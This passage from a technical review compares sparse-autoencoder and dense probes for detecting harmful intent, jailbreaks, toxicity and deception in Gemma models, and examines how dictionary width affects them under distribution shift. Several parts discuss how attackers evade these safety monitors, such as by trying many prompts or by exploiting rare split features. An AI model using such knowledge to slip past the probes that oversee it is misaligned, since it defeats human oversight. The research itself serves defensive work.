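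In the Gemini work, Kramár and colleagues found that the best type of probe varied with the kind of input. Adversarial attacks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method they tested, and attackers can also try many prompts and keep those that get past the monitor.

### Harmful intent and unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues expected sparse SAE probes to do better than dense probes on unfamiliar prompts, because they thought a probe limited to a few meaningful features would have less opportunity to learn spurious correlations. They tested this on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B.

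The researchers used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 of new kinds for testing. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, such as instructions to play a role. The researchers also turned some harmful requests into harmless tasks, for example by asking only how many words the text contains. The test prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that did not appear in training. When jailbreaks of different strengths were available, the researchers put the weaker ones in the training set to make the test harder.

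The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set well. Probes that used about 20 features could, and were nearly perfect on ordinary test prompts but distinctly worse than the dense probe on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of that gap.

To check whether the SAE was losing information, the researchers trained linear probes on its reconstruction of the activation, x̂, instead of the activation itself. The table shows how much this lowered performance.

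| SAE | Training set | Ordinary test | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times as large on the new prompts as on the ordinary test. A probe on the reconstruction has as many weights as a dense probe and does not select features, so this loss comes from the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. That part seems to matter little when other patterns in the activation lead to the same answer, but much more when those patterns no longer hold on a new kind of prompt.

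A wider dictionary might recover some of this loss, because it generally reconstructs activations better. But SAE developers usually measure reconstruction on ordinary text, and the average error can be small even when the error on unusual prompts is large. Training the SAE further on chats reduced the loss on new prompts by about a fifth, so its training text also matters.

Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why the sparse probes did poorly, and a wider dictionary would help with only some of them. If the dictionary lacks directions that are part of harmful intent, a larger one may supply them. If it has the right concepts but represents them badly, splitting its features further could make the problem worse. The dictionary may also represent spurious patterns as cleanly as real ones, in which case making the probe sparse would not favor the real ones. If harmful intent is not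 a simple combination of a few concepts, a probe would need more features at any dictionary width.

The comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team used SAE features to find and remove spurious correlations from the data before training either kind of probe. Otherwise, the dense probe might have learned those correlations too. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) similarly found no clear gain from SAE features on most datasets in tests of deception by Gemma 2 27B. SAE features did improve some probes on one dataset that mixes deception with other safety-related signals.

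### Features that fail in other languages and domains

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on eight datasets with shifted inputs, with 300 test examples each. Three shifts changed the language, three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. The team compared a single SAE probe with dense logistic regression, and the dense probe generalized better overall.

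To find out why the SAE probe did badly on three tasks, the researchers had a language model rank the probe's eight features by how relevant they seemed, then removed the least relevant ones. On two tasks, this raised the AUC on shifted inputs by 0.024 and 0.052. Both gains were small compared with the drop caused by the shift, so spurious features were not the main problem.

A feature that works in English can also fail in other languages. The feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but 0.64 when the team translated the text into French. It was less active on translations of the phrase into each of 15 other languages than on the English phrase, and it did not fire on the French version at all.

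Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured this kind of failure across many features of Gemma 3 27B. The study compared the features active on 300 English sentences with those active on reworded Russian versions. On average, 39% of the features active on either sentence in a pair were active on both, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. At 39% overlap, if both sentences activate the same number of features, about 44% of the features active on the English sentence are inactive on the Russian one.

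Some features had labels describing their content and fired on both the English and Russian versions, but they failed to fire on the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English. The labels did not reveal this weakness. Overlap between languages was nearly the same for dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features, so width alone did not make the features less stable. However, these dictionaries use Matryoshka training, which helps preserve broad features, so the result may not hold for standard SAEs.

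Shifts between subjects can hurt performance as much as shifts between languages. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether features of Gemma 2 could detect questions that the information provided doesn't answer. They selected features using 2,000 questions about short passages. On questions of the same kind, the best single features had an accuracy of about 0.8, while dense probes reached about 0.9.

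Results on other datasets varied widely for both the SAE features and the dense probe. A few features matched the dense probe on one set of similar questions, and some outperformed it considerably on questions about celebrities. Both methods did well on equations with missing values at one layer of the model but much worse at another. Combining several features raised accuracy on the original kind of question but did not beat the best single feature on new kinds.

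At the layer where transfer was poor, Heindrich and colleagues also found features that worked well on the other datasets, but these were not the features chosen using the original training questions. A dictionary can therefore contain a suitable feature that the probe does not use. The researchers suggest feature splitting as one cause but did not test this.

### Why a sparse dictionary may favor simple cues

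Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical reason why SAE features might represent a cue better than the behavior it accompanies. They describe an activation as

h = a × v₁ + b × g

where v₁ is the direction of a simple cue that is always present, such as the word "wait" in a chain of reasoning. The vector g represents everything that varies between instances of the behavior, and it is spread randomly over m other directions. An L1 penalty of λ, added to the squared reconstruction error, reduces the value along each direction by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that.

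Suppose a = b = 1, so that the two parts have equal squared length on average, and λ = 0.2. The cue's value falls from 1 to 0.9. If m is 1,000, a typical value along each of the other directions is 0.03, well below the threshold of 0.1. Less than 0.2% of the squared length of g then remains, according to the paper's formula.

This happens even though the dictionary in the theorem already contains every direction it needs, so adding missing directions cannot fix it. Through feature splitting, a wider SAE could learn separate features for common versions of the behavior, but the cue would still be the only feature present in every version. A selection rule that compares average values would then tend to rank the cue first.

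Ma and colleagues also tested real SAEs in 22 combinations of language model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features that differed most between reasoning and other text. Between 45% and 90% of these fired when the team added a few associated words to text without reasoning. None of the features they examined passed all their tests for tracking reasoning itself. Like reasoning, harmful intent comes in many forms and often occurs with characteristic words, so features for harmful intent could have the same problem.

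### New combinations of familiar concepts

An attack can be new because it combines concepts that appeared only separately in training. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with artificial data whose true concepts are known. In a simple version, the training data pairs concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data pairs concept 1 with concept 3. A probe for concept 1 that partly relies on concept 2 does well in training but fails on the new pair.

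SAE features had no consistent advantage over a dense probe. For each activation, the researchers also searched for a sparse combination of dictionary directions that reproduces it, instead of using an SAE's encoder. When the search used the true directions, a classifier on the result was about 97% accurate on new combinations. Searching with the directions an SAE had learned didn't help much, because many of them were wrong.

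This limits what width can achieve, since adding features helps only if their directions are accurate. The experiments included dictionaries of 50 to 10,000 features, but the number of true concepts and the size of the activations grew with them, so the results don't isolate the effect of width. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested real language models, but only on ordinary test data.

### How width could hurt or help under shift

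Feature splitting can harm a probe more under a distribution shift than an ordinary test suggests. Suppose a wide dictionary has a separate feature for one kind of harmful request, and this kind makes up 0.1% of harmful prompts. With 500 positive training examples, there is a 61% chance that none of them activates the feature, in which case the probe puts no weight on it. This barely changes the score on an ordinary test, where only about 0.1% of the positives are of this kind. But if attackers learn that such requests get through and use them half the time, the probe could miss half of all attacks. A narrower dictionary might have a broader feature that catches these requests.

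Unusual prompts may also activate a larger number of unfamiliar features. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that typos and jailbreaks increase the number of concepts active inside a language model, many of them irrelevant to the prompt. If a probe has no weight on these features, they add nothing to its score. But a feature that fired on a few training prompts by chance can have a small, meaningless weight, and many such features firing together could shift the score.

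On the other hand, a wider dictionary may separate concepts that a narrow one confuses. A narrow dictionary might have one feature for violent subjects but none for questions about the text itself. A probe would then flag a request to count the words in a violent passage. If a wider dictionary had a feature for such questions, the probe could learn a negative weight for it that cancels the false alarm. The probe can learn that weight only if the training set includes harmless prompts on violent subjects, since otherwise the subject alone predicts every label correctly. A wider dictionary therefore also needs more varied training data, or the probe may not use the new feature.

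### Tests that vary both width and the kind of input

None of the tests of trained probes described so far isolates the effect of width under shift. Kantamneni and colleagues and Heindrich and colleagues each used dictionaries of 131,072 features for their shifted data, while Smith and colleagues focused on sparsity and on the text used to train the SAE. (The next section takes up the tests of toxicity probes across languages by Gallifant and colleagues.)

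Medical search provides a more direct comparison. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on text embeddings and used the features to match medical questions with relevant documents. They trained on one collection and tested on it and five others. When each text could activate at most 256 features, the narrowest SAE did as well as or better than the wider ones on all six collections. When many more features could be active, wider SAEs did better on the training collection but the same or worse on the other five.

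The second result would be expected if the extra features had learned patterns specific to the training collection. However, Bouchacourt and Brison used labels to train the dictionary, so a larger dictionary had more parameters to fit to those labels. The risk of learning such patterns is smaller for SAEs trained without labels.

Another matching task shows that the effect of width can depend on how heavily rare features are weighted. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million features, with L0 nearly constant, on two sets of formal mathematics. When rare features were weighted more heavily, the matching score on one set rose from 0.817 to 0.935 as the dictionary widened, while the score on the other leveled off at about 65,000 features. When all features were weighted equally, wider dictionaries did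 slightly worse, and one very common feature for mathematical notation was among the largest contributors to almost every correct match. The task involved no trained probe, but the results suggest that tests of width under shift should try more than one way of scaling the features.

A researcher could test safety probes directly by dividing the attacks into families, such as role play, translation and very long prompts. They would train a probe at each width on all but two families, choose the penalty using one of the two, measure performance on the other, and repeat this for other pairs. The penalty is chosen on an unfamiliar family because choosing it on ordinary validation data can select a probe that relies on a spurious correlation. The number of families limits the test's precision, since even a thousand prompts from one family show how the probe handles only one kind of shift.

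## Why published tests of width disagree

Widening a dictionary improved probes in some tests, made them worse in others and made no difference in the rest. Few of the tests changed only the width. They also differ in how many features and tokens the probe uses, the treatment of L0 and the measure used to compare dictionaries, and some of these choices affect the results more than width does.

Early work favored large dictionaries. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported that its measures of feature quality generally improved with dictionary size. One of these measures was the loss of the best single-feature probe. A wider dictionary has more chances to do well on this measure because it needs only one matching feature.

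### The 2024 result and its reversal

The clearest result in favor of width came from a 2024 post by Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, who later led the 2025 study. They trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B for over 60 classification tasks, using 2 to 1,024 examples. Each SAE probe used the last token's values for the 100 features with the largest mean differences, with a tuned L2 penalty. For every combination of width and L0, they counted how often the SAE probe had a higher test AUC than the best of five methods applied directly to activations. The dictionary with a million features and an L0 of 193 did so most often, by a clear margin. They credited its high-quality features and low reconstruction error, but found the result a little surprising because they had expected feature splitting to hurt wide dictionaries on simple concepts.

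A few months later, Kantamneni and colleagues found no advantage for wider dictionaries. They used 113 tasks, up to 1,024 training examples, an L1 penalty and values of k from 1 to 512. Test AUC, averaged over tasks, k and L0, fell slightly as the dictionaries got wider, with a slope close to zero. A higher L0 and a larger k both raised AUC.

The 2025 study changed the tasks, penalty, k, training sizes and scoring at once, so it is unclear which change removed the widest dictionary's lead. The scoring and the tasks are the most likely causes.

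Counting wins against a strong baseline favors dictionaries with variable results, just as counting wins among several dictionaries does. Suppose, as an invented example, that probes on a narrow dictionary score 0.02 AUC below the baseline on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across tasks. They would win on about 16% of tasks. Probes on a wide dictionary that score 0.03 below the baseline on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06, would win on about 31%. The wide dictionary wins about twice as often despite its lower average. Subhash and Josh noticed that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when training data were scarce, but they didn't report how this variation depended on width. Anyone with the original scores could check for this bias by averaging them instead of counting wins.

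The mix of tasks also changed. In 21 of the 113 tasks, the probe has to detect a specific phrase, such as "living room" or "blood pressure". A wide dictionary is likely to have an exact feature for such a phrase, and in the 2024 post these were the tasks where SAE probes handled wrong training labels best. If all 21 were already in the 2024 collection, they made up about a third of it, compared with 19% in 2025. Suppose a wide dictionary gains 0.015 in AUC on phrase tasks and loses 0.005 on the rest. Its average advantage would then fall from +0.002 in the first collection to −0.001 in the second without any change in the probes. This explanation is only a guess, because neither version breaks down the effect of width by type of task. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task.

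An average over tasks can also hide a useful feature that only a wide dictionary has. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature in the million-feature dictionary that fires on ungrammatical sentences. Its AUC on a standard grammar test was only 0.76, but many of its apparent mistakes were ungrammatical sentences that the test had labelled grammatical. When three language models relabelled 1,000 sentences by majority vote, they disagreed with the original label on 25%. On those sentences, the single feature was more accurate than a 128-feature probe or a dense probe. The team didn't report whether narrower dictionaries have a similar feature.

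The theory gives a simple reason for the flat average in the 2025 comparison of widths. With 512 examples of each class, chance alone would produce 16 features that separate the classes by at least about 0.21 standard deviations in a dictionary of 16,384, and by at least about 0.27 in one of a million. The informative features that these displace from the wider dictionary's top 16 would each have an AUC below 0.58 on their own, so losing them makes little difference. With 10 examples of each class the loss would be much larger, but the 2025 comparison didn't include small training sets.

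The two versions also report different results for training with wrong labels, and width may be part of the reason. In 2024, SAE probes beat dense logistic regression on more than 60% of tasks when a large share of the training labels was wrong. In 2025, SAE probes did worse than dense ones on average in the same kind of test. The 2024 probes used the million-feature dictionary, 100 selected features and an L2 penalty. The 2025 probes used a dictionary with 16 thousand features, 128 selected features and an L1 penalty. Nobody has repeated the test with only one of these changed.

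### Comparing widths at equal L0

Newer results can separate the effect of width from that of L0. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, mainly introduce a new way to train dictionaries. For comparison, they scored 40 Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with seven widths from 16 thousand to a million, on the same 113 tasks. Their probes used one, two or five selected features from the last token, with a tuned L1 penalty.

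The next table compares the narrowest and widest dictionaries at the L0 values of the widest. The scores for the narrowest are interpolated from their scores at the two nearest L0 values.

| L0 | AUC, k = 1, 16k features | AUC, k = 1, 1M features | AUC, k = 5, 16k features | AUC, k = 5, 1M features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.754 | 0.739 | 0.828 | 0.808 |
| 58 | 0.778 | 0.755 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
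| 73 | 0.783 | 0.771 | 0.850 | 0.830 |
| 107 | 0.789 | 0.780 | 0.855 | 0.839 |
| 207 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.859 | 0.851 |

At low L0, the wide dictionary is clearly worse. The gap narrows as L0 rises, and at an L0 of 207 the two are about equal for single-feature probes. Some of the remaining differences could be due to chance, since there is only one dictionary for each combination. In the dictionaries that Vafaii and colleagues trained themselves, changing the random seed typically changed the average AUC by about 0.003 for k = 1 and 0.002 for k = 5. If the Gemma Scope dictionaries vary as much, chance is an unlikely explanation for gaps of at least about 0.008 for k = 1 or 0.006 for k = 5. All the differences are that large except the one for k = 1 at an L0 of 207.

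This pattern fits feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues found to increase with both width and sparsity. *Sparse but Wrong* found that features mix when L0 is too low, which could also explain the pattern if wide dictionaries need a higher L0 than narrow ones. Vafaii and colleagues didn't measure absorption, so their scores don't show which explanation applies. The wide dictionary was also trained on more text in total but less per feature.

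L0 can distort a comparison even when researchers average over it. In this collection, the highest available L0 is 445 for dictionaries with 16 thousand features and 207 for those with a million. A plain average over all the released dictionaries therefore compares denser narrow dictionaries with sparser wide ones. For k = 5, the narrow dictionaries lead by 0.025 in this average but by only 0.018 at matched L0. For k = 1, the lead shrinks from 0.020 to 0.011. Kantamneni and colleagues averaged this way for a different model and layer, so some of the slight decline they found may have the same cause.

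The best width also depends on k and on the score used, so studies that report different measures could disagree about it. If a developer compares only the densest dictionary of each width, the best one for k = 1 has 131 thousand features by accuracy and 32 thousand by AUC. For k = 5, it has 65 thousand features by accuracy and 16 thousand by AUC. The best widths score almost the same, so small changes in the method can reorder them.

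*Shaped SAEs* provides more evidence that the benchmark matters. It compared dictionaries on the 113 tasks and on the 36 tasks of SAEBench, which averages each feature over all tokens and provides 4,000 training examples per task. A new SAE design clearly beat older ones on SAEBench but was only marginally better on the 113 tasks. The new design was tested at four values of L0, from 40 to 320. The highest value was best in every setting on the 113 tasks, but not always on SAEBench. Differences between widths could also depend on the benchmark.

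### The same widths with different training methods

Vafaii and colleagues also trained dictionaries of four widths on equal amounts of text, about 50 million tokens, with several random seeds for each. This removes two weaknesses of the comparisons that use public dictionaries. Their four training methods gave different answers about width, as the average accuracies over the 113 tasks show:

| Training method | k = 1, 16k | k = 1, 524k | k = 5, 16k | k = 5, 524k |
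|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| Matryoshka | 0.768 | 0.774 | 0.810 | 0.813 |
| Mean-field | 0.761 | 0.751 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
| BeFOND | 0.771 | 0.789 | 0.812 | 0.817 |

BatchTopK is a standard design that keeps only the largest feature values across a batch of tokens. A 32-fold increase in width barely changed its scores or those of the Matryoshka dictionaries. Scores fell with width for the mean-field dictionaries and rose for BeFOND, the paper's new method.

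BeFOND computes the feature values for each activation in repeated steps rather than with an encoder. During these steps, features that account for the same part of the activation suppress one another. BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns. Under ordinary gradient descent, a feature that fires rarely gets small updates on average, so it learns slowly. For a simplified case with fixed feature values, the paper proves that if the most common feature fires 1,000 times as often as the rarest, the slowest-learning direction takes at least 1,000 times as long as the fastest to lose the same fraction of its error. BeFOND corrects for this, so rare and common features learn at the same rate under the theorem's conditions.

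Wide dictionaries consist largely of rare features, so slow learning of these features could explain why extra width helps standard SAEs so little. The mean-field method partly tests this explanation because it finds feature values in repeated steps, as BeFOND does, but learns its dictionary with a standard optimizer. Its scores fell with width, but the two methods also differ in other ways, and the mean-field training needed special measures to remain stable. Experiments on artificial data support the explanation more directly, since BeFOND recovered the rarest quarter of the true features better than the other methods did.

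Much of BeFOND's AUC gain from width only brought it level with BatchTopK. Its single-feature AUC rose from 0.781 at 16 thousand features to 0.805 at 524 thousand, while BatchTopK's rose from 0.798 to 0.803. The team also used different training settings at the largest width, and training BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long as training BatchTopK.

The flat BatchTopK scores help explain the decline in Gemma Scope. Vafaii and colleagues chose L0 separately for each width, and their choice for BatchTopK rose from 400 at 16 thousand features to 800 at 524 thousand. The highest L0 available in Gemma Scope at 524 thousand features is 227. At that width, an average BatchTopK feature fired roughly 76,000 times in training, while an average Gemma Scope feature fired roughly 3.5 million times. Yet the BatchTopK dictionary was slightly more accurate at k = 5. A shortage of training text is therefore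 unlikely to have caused Gemma Scope's decline, and a low L0 is a more likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because the dictionaries also differ in their training objective and in how the team rescaled the activations.

Together with the tests above, Bussmann and colleagues' comparison of Matryoshka dictionaries with other types suggests that width has no fixed effect on k-sparse probes. Greater width makes the probes worse if training damages the broad features or leaves the rare ones poorly learned.

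### Whole-dictionary probes on safety tasks

Gallifant and colleagues ran the only one of these tests in which the probe uses every feature. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and the instruction-tuned 9B model, at an early, a middle and a late layer of each. The safety tasks included detecting toxic text, jailbreaks and unsafe instructions. They summed each feature over all the tokens of a text, trained a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on these sums, and scored it by five-fold cross-validation. At each width, they used the dictionary whose L0 was closest to 100.

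Wider dictionaries had lower average scores in every configuration, and the decline was steepest when the team didn't binarize the sums. The team tested only two widths per model (16 thousand and 65 thousand for the 2B model, 16 thousand and 131 thousand for the others), so it is unclear whether the decline continues or levels off. But the decline appeared in three models, and matching L0 makes this a cleaner comparison than most. The paper suggests that wider dictionaries may have less discriminating features.

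Gallifant and colleagues describe their result as surprisingly different from that of the 2024 post by Subhash and Josh. Their result conflicts much less with the 2025 version, which found that k-sparse probes declined slightly as width increased, while Gallifant and colleagues found a clearer decline for whole-dictionary probes. Theory predicts this difference, because a wider dictionary gives the whole-dictionary probe more weights to learn but not the k-sparse probe.

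The size of the effect probably depends on the penalty. The paper names the type of penalty but refers readers to a code repository for the detailed settings, and it doesn't describe tuning the penalty separately for each width. A penalty fixed across widths could cause a decline in either of two ways, which binarization helps to distinguish.

The L2 penalty can shrink the weights of rare features too much. If all features are equally common and L0 is 100, a feature fires on about 12% of 20-token texts in a dictionary of 16,384 features and on 1.5% in one of 131,072. With 1,000 texts, feature values of 0 or 1 and an L2 penalty of 10, the typical feature keeps 91% of its weight in the narrow dictionary and 60% in the wide one, according to Larsson and Wallin's formula. This problem should be worse with binarized features. Suppose a feature's sum is 30 on every text where it fires. To add 1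 to the score, it needs a weight of 1/30 without binarization and 1 with it, so binarizing makes the L2 penalty on the same effect 900 times as large.

The penalty could also be too weak, which would let the probe fit chance patterns in the extra features. This should be worse without binarization, because the penalty has almost no effect when the sums are large. Gallifant and colleagues found a steeper decline without binarization, so a weak penalty is the better of the two explanations. But raw sums have other problems, since they grow with the length of the text and a few very large values can dominate the fit. Tuning the penalty for each width, with and without binarization, would show how much of the decline remains.

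A probe is also less likely to memorize single training texts when its features are summed over tokens than when it uses only the last token. In the example above, the average feature in the wide dictionary fires on about 15 of the 1,000 texts, so if all features were equally common, few would fire on only one text. Real dictionaries have many much rarer features, but memorization through single-text features would still be a better explanation for the results of a last-token test than for the results of this summed test.

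Double descent could also have contributed to the decline, but only if the wider dictionary had about as many features as there were training examples and the penalty was too weak to remove the peak in test error. The paper doesn't give the number of training examples for each task, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

### Results across languages

Gallifant and colleagues also trained toxicity probes in one language and tested them in another, using English, German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Probes trained and tested in the same language did best, with an F1 score above 0.99 for English. English-trained probes lost 15% to 20% of their F1 score on Spanish, Russian and German texts. Translating the test texts into English worked no better than training probes on the original language.

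Whole-dictionary probes had little or no advantage over dense probes in scores averaged over languages. At the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the average F1 was 0.794 for whole-dictionary probes and 0.792 for dense probes. For the instruction-tuned model, the scores were 0.784 and 0.770. At the early layer of both models, the dense probes were slightly ahead. The dense probes used only the last token, while the SAE probes used all tokens, so the dense probes might have scored higher if they had also used all tokens.

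The most important features differ between languages. The team listed the 20 most important features for a probe trained in each language and measured each list's overlap with the English list. The overlap was often between 0.06 and 0.26, or roughly 2 to 8 shared features. Yet an English-trained probe reached an F1 score of 0.888 on Russian. A whole-dictionary probe spreads its weight over thousands of features, so it can apparently transfer even if the top ones don't.

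Transfer between languages would be a good setting for testing width under distribution shift. A wider dictionary might split a feature for insults into separate features for English and Russian insults, and a probe trained on English would then have no weight on the Russian one. The team used dictionaries of two widths, but its main comparisons are between languages, layers and methods. The decline it measured with width is therefore for the safety tasks as a whole and doesn't show whether transfer declines more.

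### The dispute over binarization

The two 2025 studies disagree about binarization as well as width. Gallifant and colleagues found that binarized sums over the whole dictionary beat both dense probes and a simple word-count method. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to reproduce the benefit and found that binarizing made performance worse.

Gallifant and colleagues summed each feature over the tokens and then applied a threshold of 1, while Kantamneni and colleagues applied the same threshold to each feature's maximum. A feature with a value of 0.5 on each of four tokens counts as active under the first rule, because its sum is 2, but is set to zero under the second, because its maximum is 0.5. Binarization also has less to correct after taking a maximum, because a maximum doesn't grow in proportion to the length of a text.

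The probes also differed. Kantamneni and colleagues used 128 selected features with an L1 penalty tuned over a wide range. This tuning can adapt the penalty to the scale of the features, so binarizing mainly discards information about how strongly each feature fired. With an L2 penalty on the whole dictionary, binarizing also limits the influence of very large sums and can add regularization that the probe would otherwise lack. Both findings could be correct for the probes that produced them.

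Results within the Gallifant study support this reading. When the team kept only the 20 or 50 strongest features on each token before summing, binarization could make the scores worse. Keeping only the strongest features already removes many of the weak values that binarization would filter out. No published test has varied pooling, the number of features and the penalty one at a time, which is needed to settle the dispute.

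### The tests side by side

The table lists the tests and the results we would expect from theory. These expectations came after the results, so agreement is weaker evidence for the theory than a successful prediction would be. The column for Bussmann and colleagues gives the standard training size of the benchmark they used.

| | Subhash and Josh | Kantamneni and colleagues | Gallifant and colleagues | Bussmann and colleagues | Vafaii and colleagues, Gemma Scope | Vafaii and colleagues, new dictionaries |
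|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widths | Several, up to 1M | 16k to 1M | 16k and 65k, or 16k and 131k | 4k, 16k, 65k | Seven, 16k to 1M | 16k, 65k, 131k, 524k |
| Training examples (n) | 2 to 1,024 | Up to 1,024 | Not stated | 4,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pooling | Last token | Last token | Sum | Mean | Last token | Last token |
| Features in the probe | 100 | 1 to 512 | All | 1 | 1, 2 or 5 | 1 or 5 |
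| Penalty | L2, tuned | L1, tuned | L2, tuning not stated | Not stated | L1, tuned | L1, tuned |
| Treatment of L0 | Each value scored separately | Averaged over all values | Closest to 100 | Averaged over three values | Each value scored separately | Chosen for each width |
| How the winner was chosen | Share of wins on test AUC | Average test AUC | Average cross-validated score | Average score | Average test scores | Average test scores over seeds |
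| Effect of more width | Better | Almost none, slightly worse | Worse | Matryoshka steady or better, others often worse | Worse at low L0, small at high L0 | Better, flat or worse, depending on the training method |
| What theory suggests | Worse at small n, otherwise depends on the task | Close to none | Worse, less so with a tuned penalty | Worse unless broad features survive | Worse, mainly at low L0 | Depends on how well training preserves broad features and learns rare ones |

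Tyagi and Heimersheim's comparison also went against the wider dictionary, but its lower L0 could account for some or all of the difference.

### What the theory leaves unexplained

The 2024 result is the hardest to reconcile with the theory because the widest dictionary won most often across training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples. On a logarithmic scale, half of those sizes are below about 45 examples, where a wide dictionary should have the most trouble with both chance associations and parts of a concept missing from the training data. The result could be due to how wins were counted, or to a real advantage on phrase tasks, where a feature that matches the phrase exactly is easy to identify even from a handful of examples.

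In the Gemma Scope scores, the narrow dictionary's lead grew at every L0 in the table when the probe went from one feature to five. If wide dictionaries did worse only because they split concepts into many parts, the extra features should have helped them catch up. Five features may be too few to reassemble a concept with dozens of parts, but this doesn't explain why the gap widened. Perhaps the best feature in a wide dictionary matches the concept well, and the next four overlap with it or cover only rare cases. A selection rule that scores features one at a time would not account for the overlap. Repeating the comparison with k = 16 and k = 128 would show whether the wide dictionary catches up.

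Whole-dictionary probes also did better with few labels than the worst-case theory suggests. Under Ng's lower bound for L2 regularization, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of features. Gallifant and colleagues trained toxicity probes on as little as 5% of the training data, and reported F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 for binarized whole-dictionary probes, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for dense probes and 0.75 to 0.80 for probes on a few selected features. Toxicity is a broad concept that probably affects many features at once, which would make the task closer to the latent-space model, where extra features act as repeated measurements. But in that model a wider dictionary should also do slightly better, and Gallifant and colleagues found that wider dictionaries did worse.

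Some of the theory's strongest predictions remain untested. None of these studies trained a whole-dictionary probe on a million features. No published study compares widths for a whole-dictionary probe that reads only the last token, where features that appear in only one training prompt should matter most.
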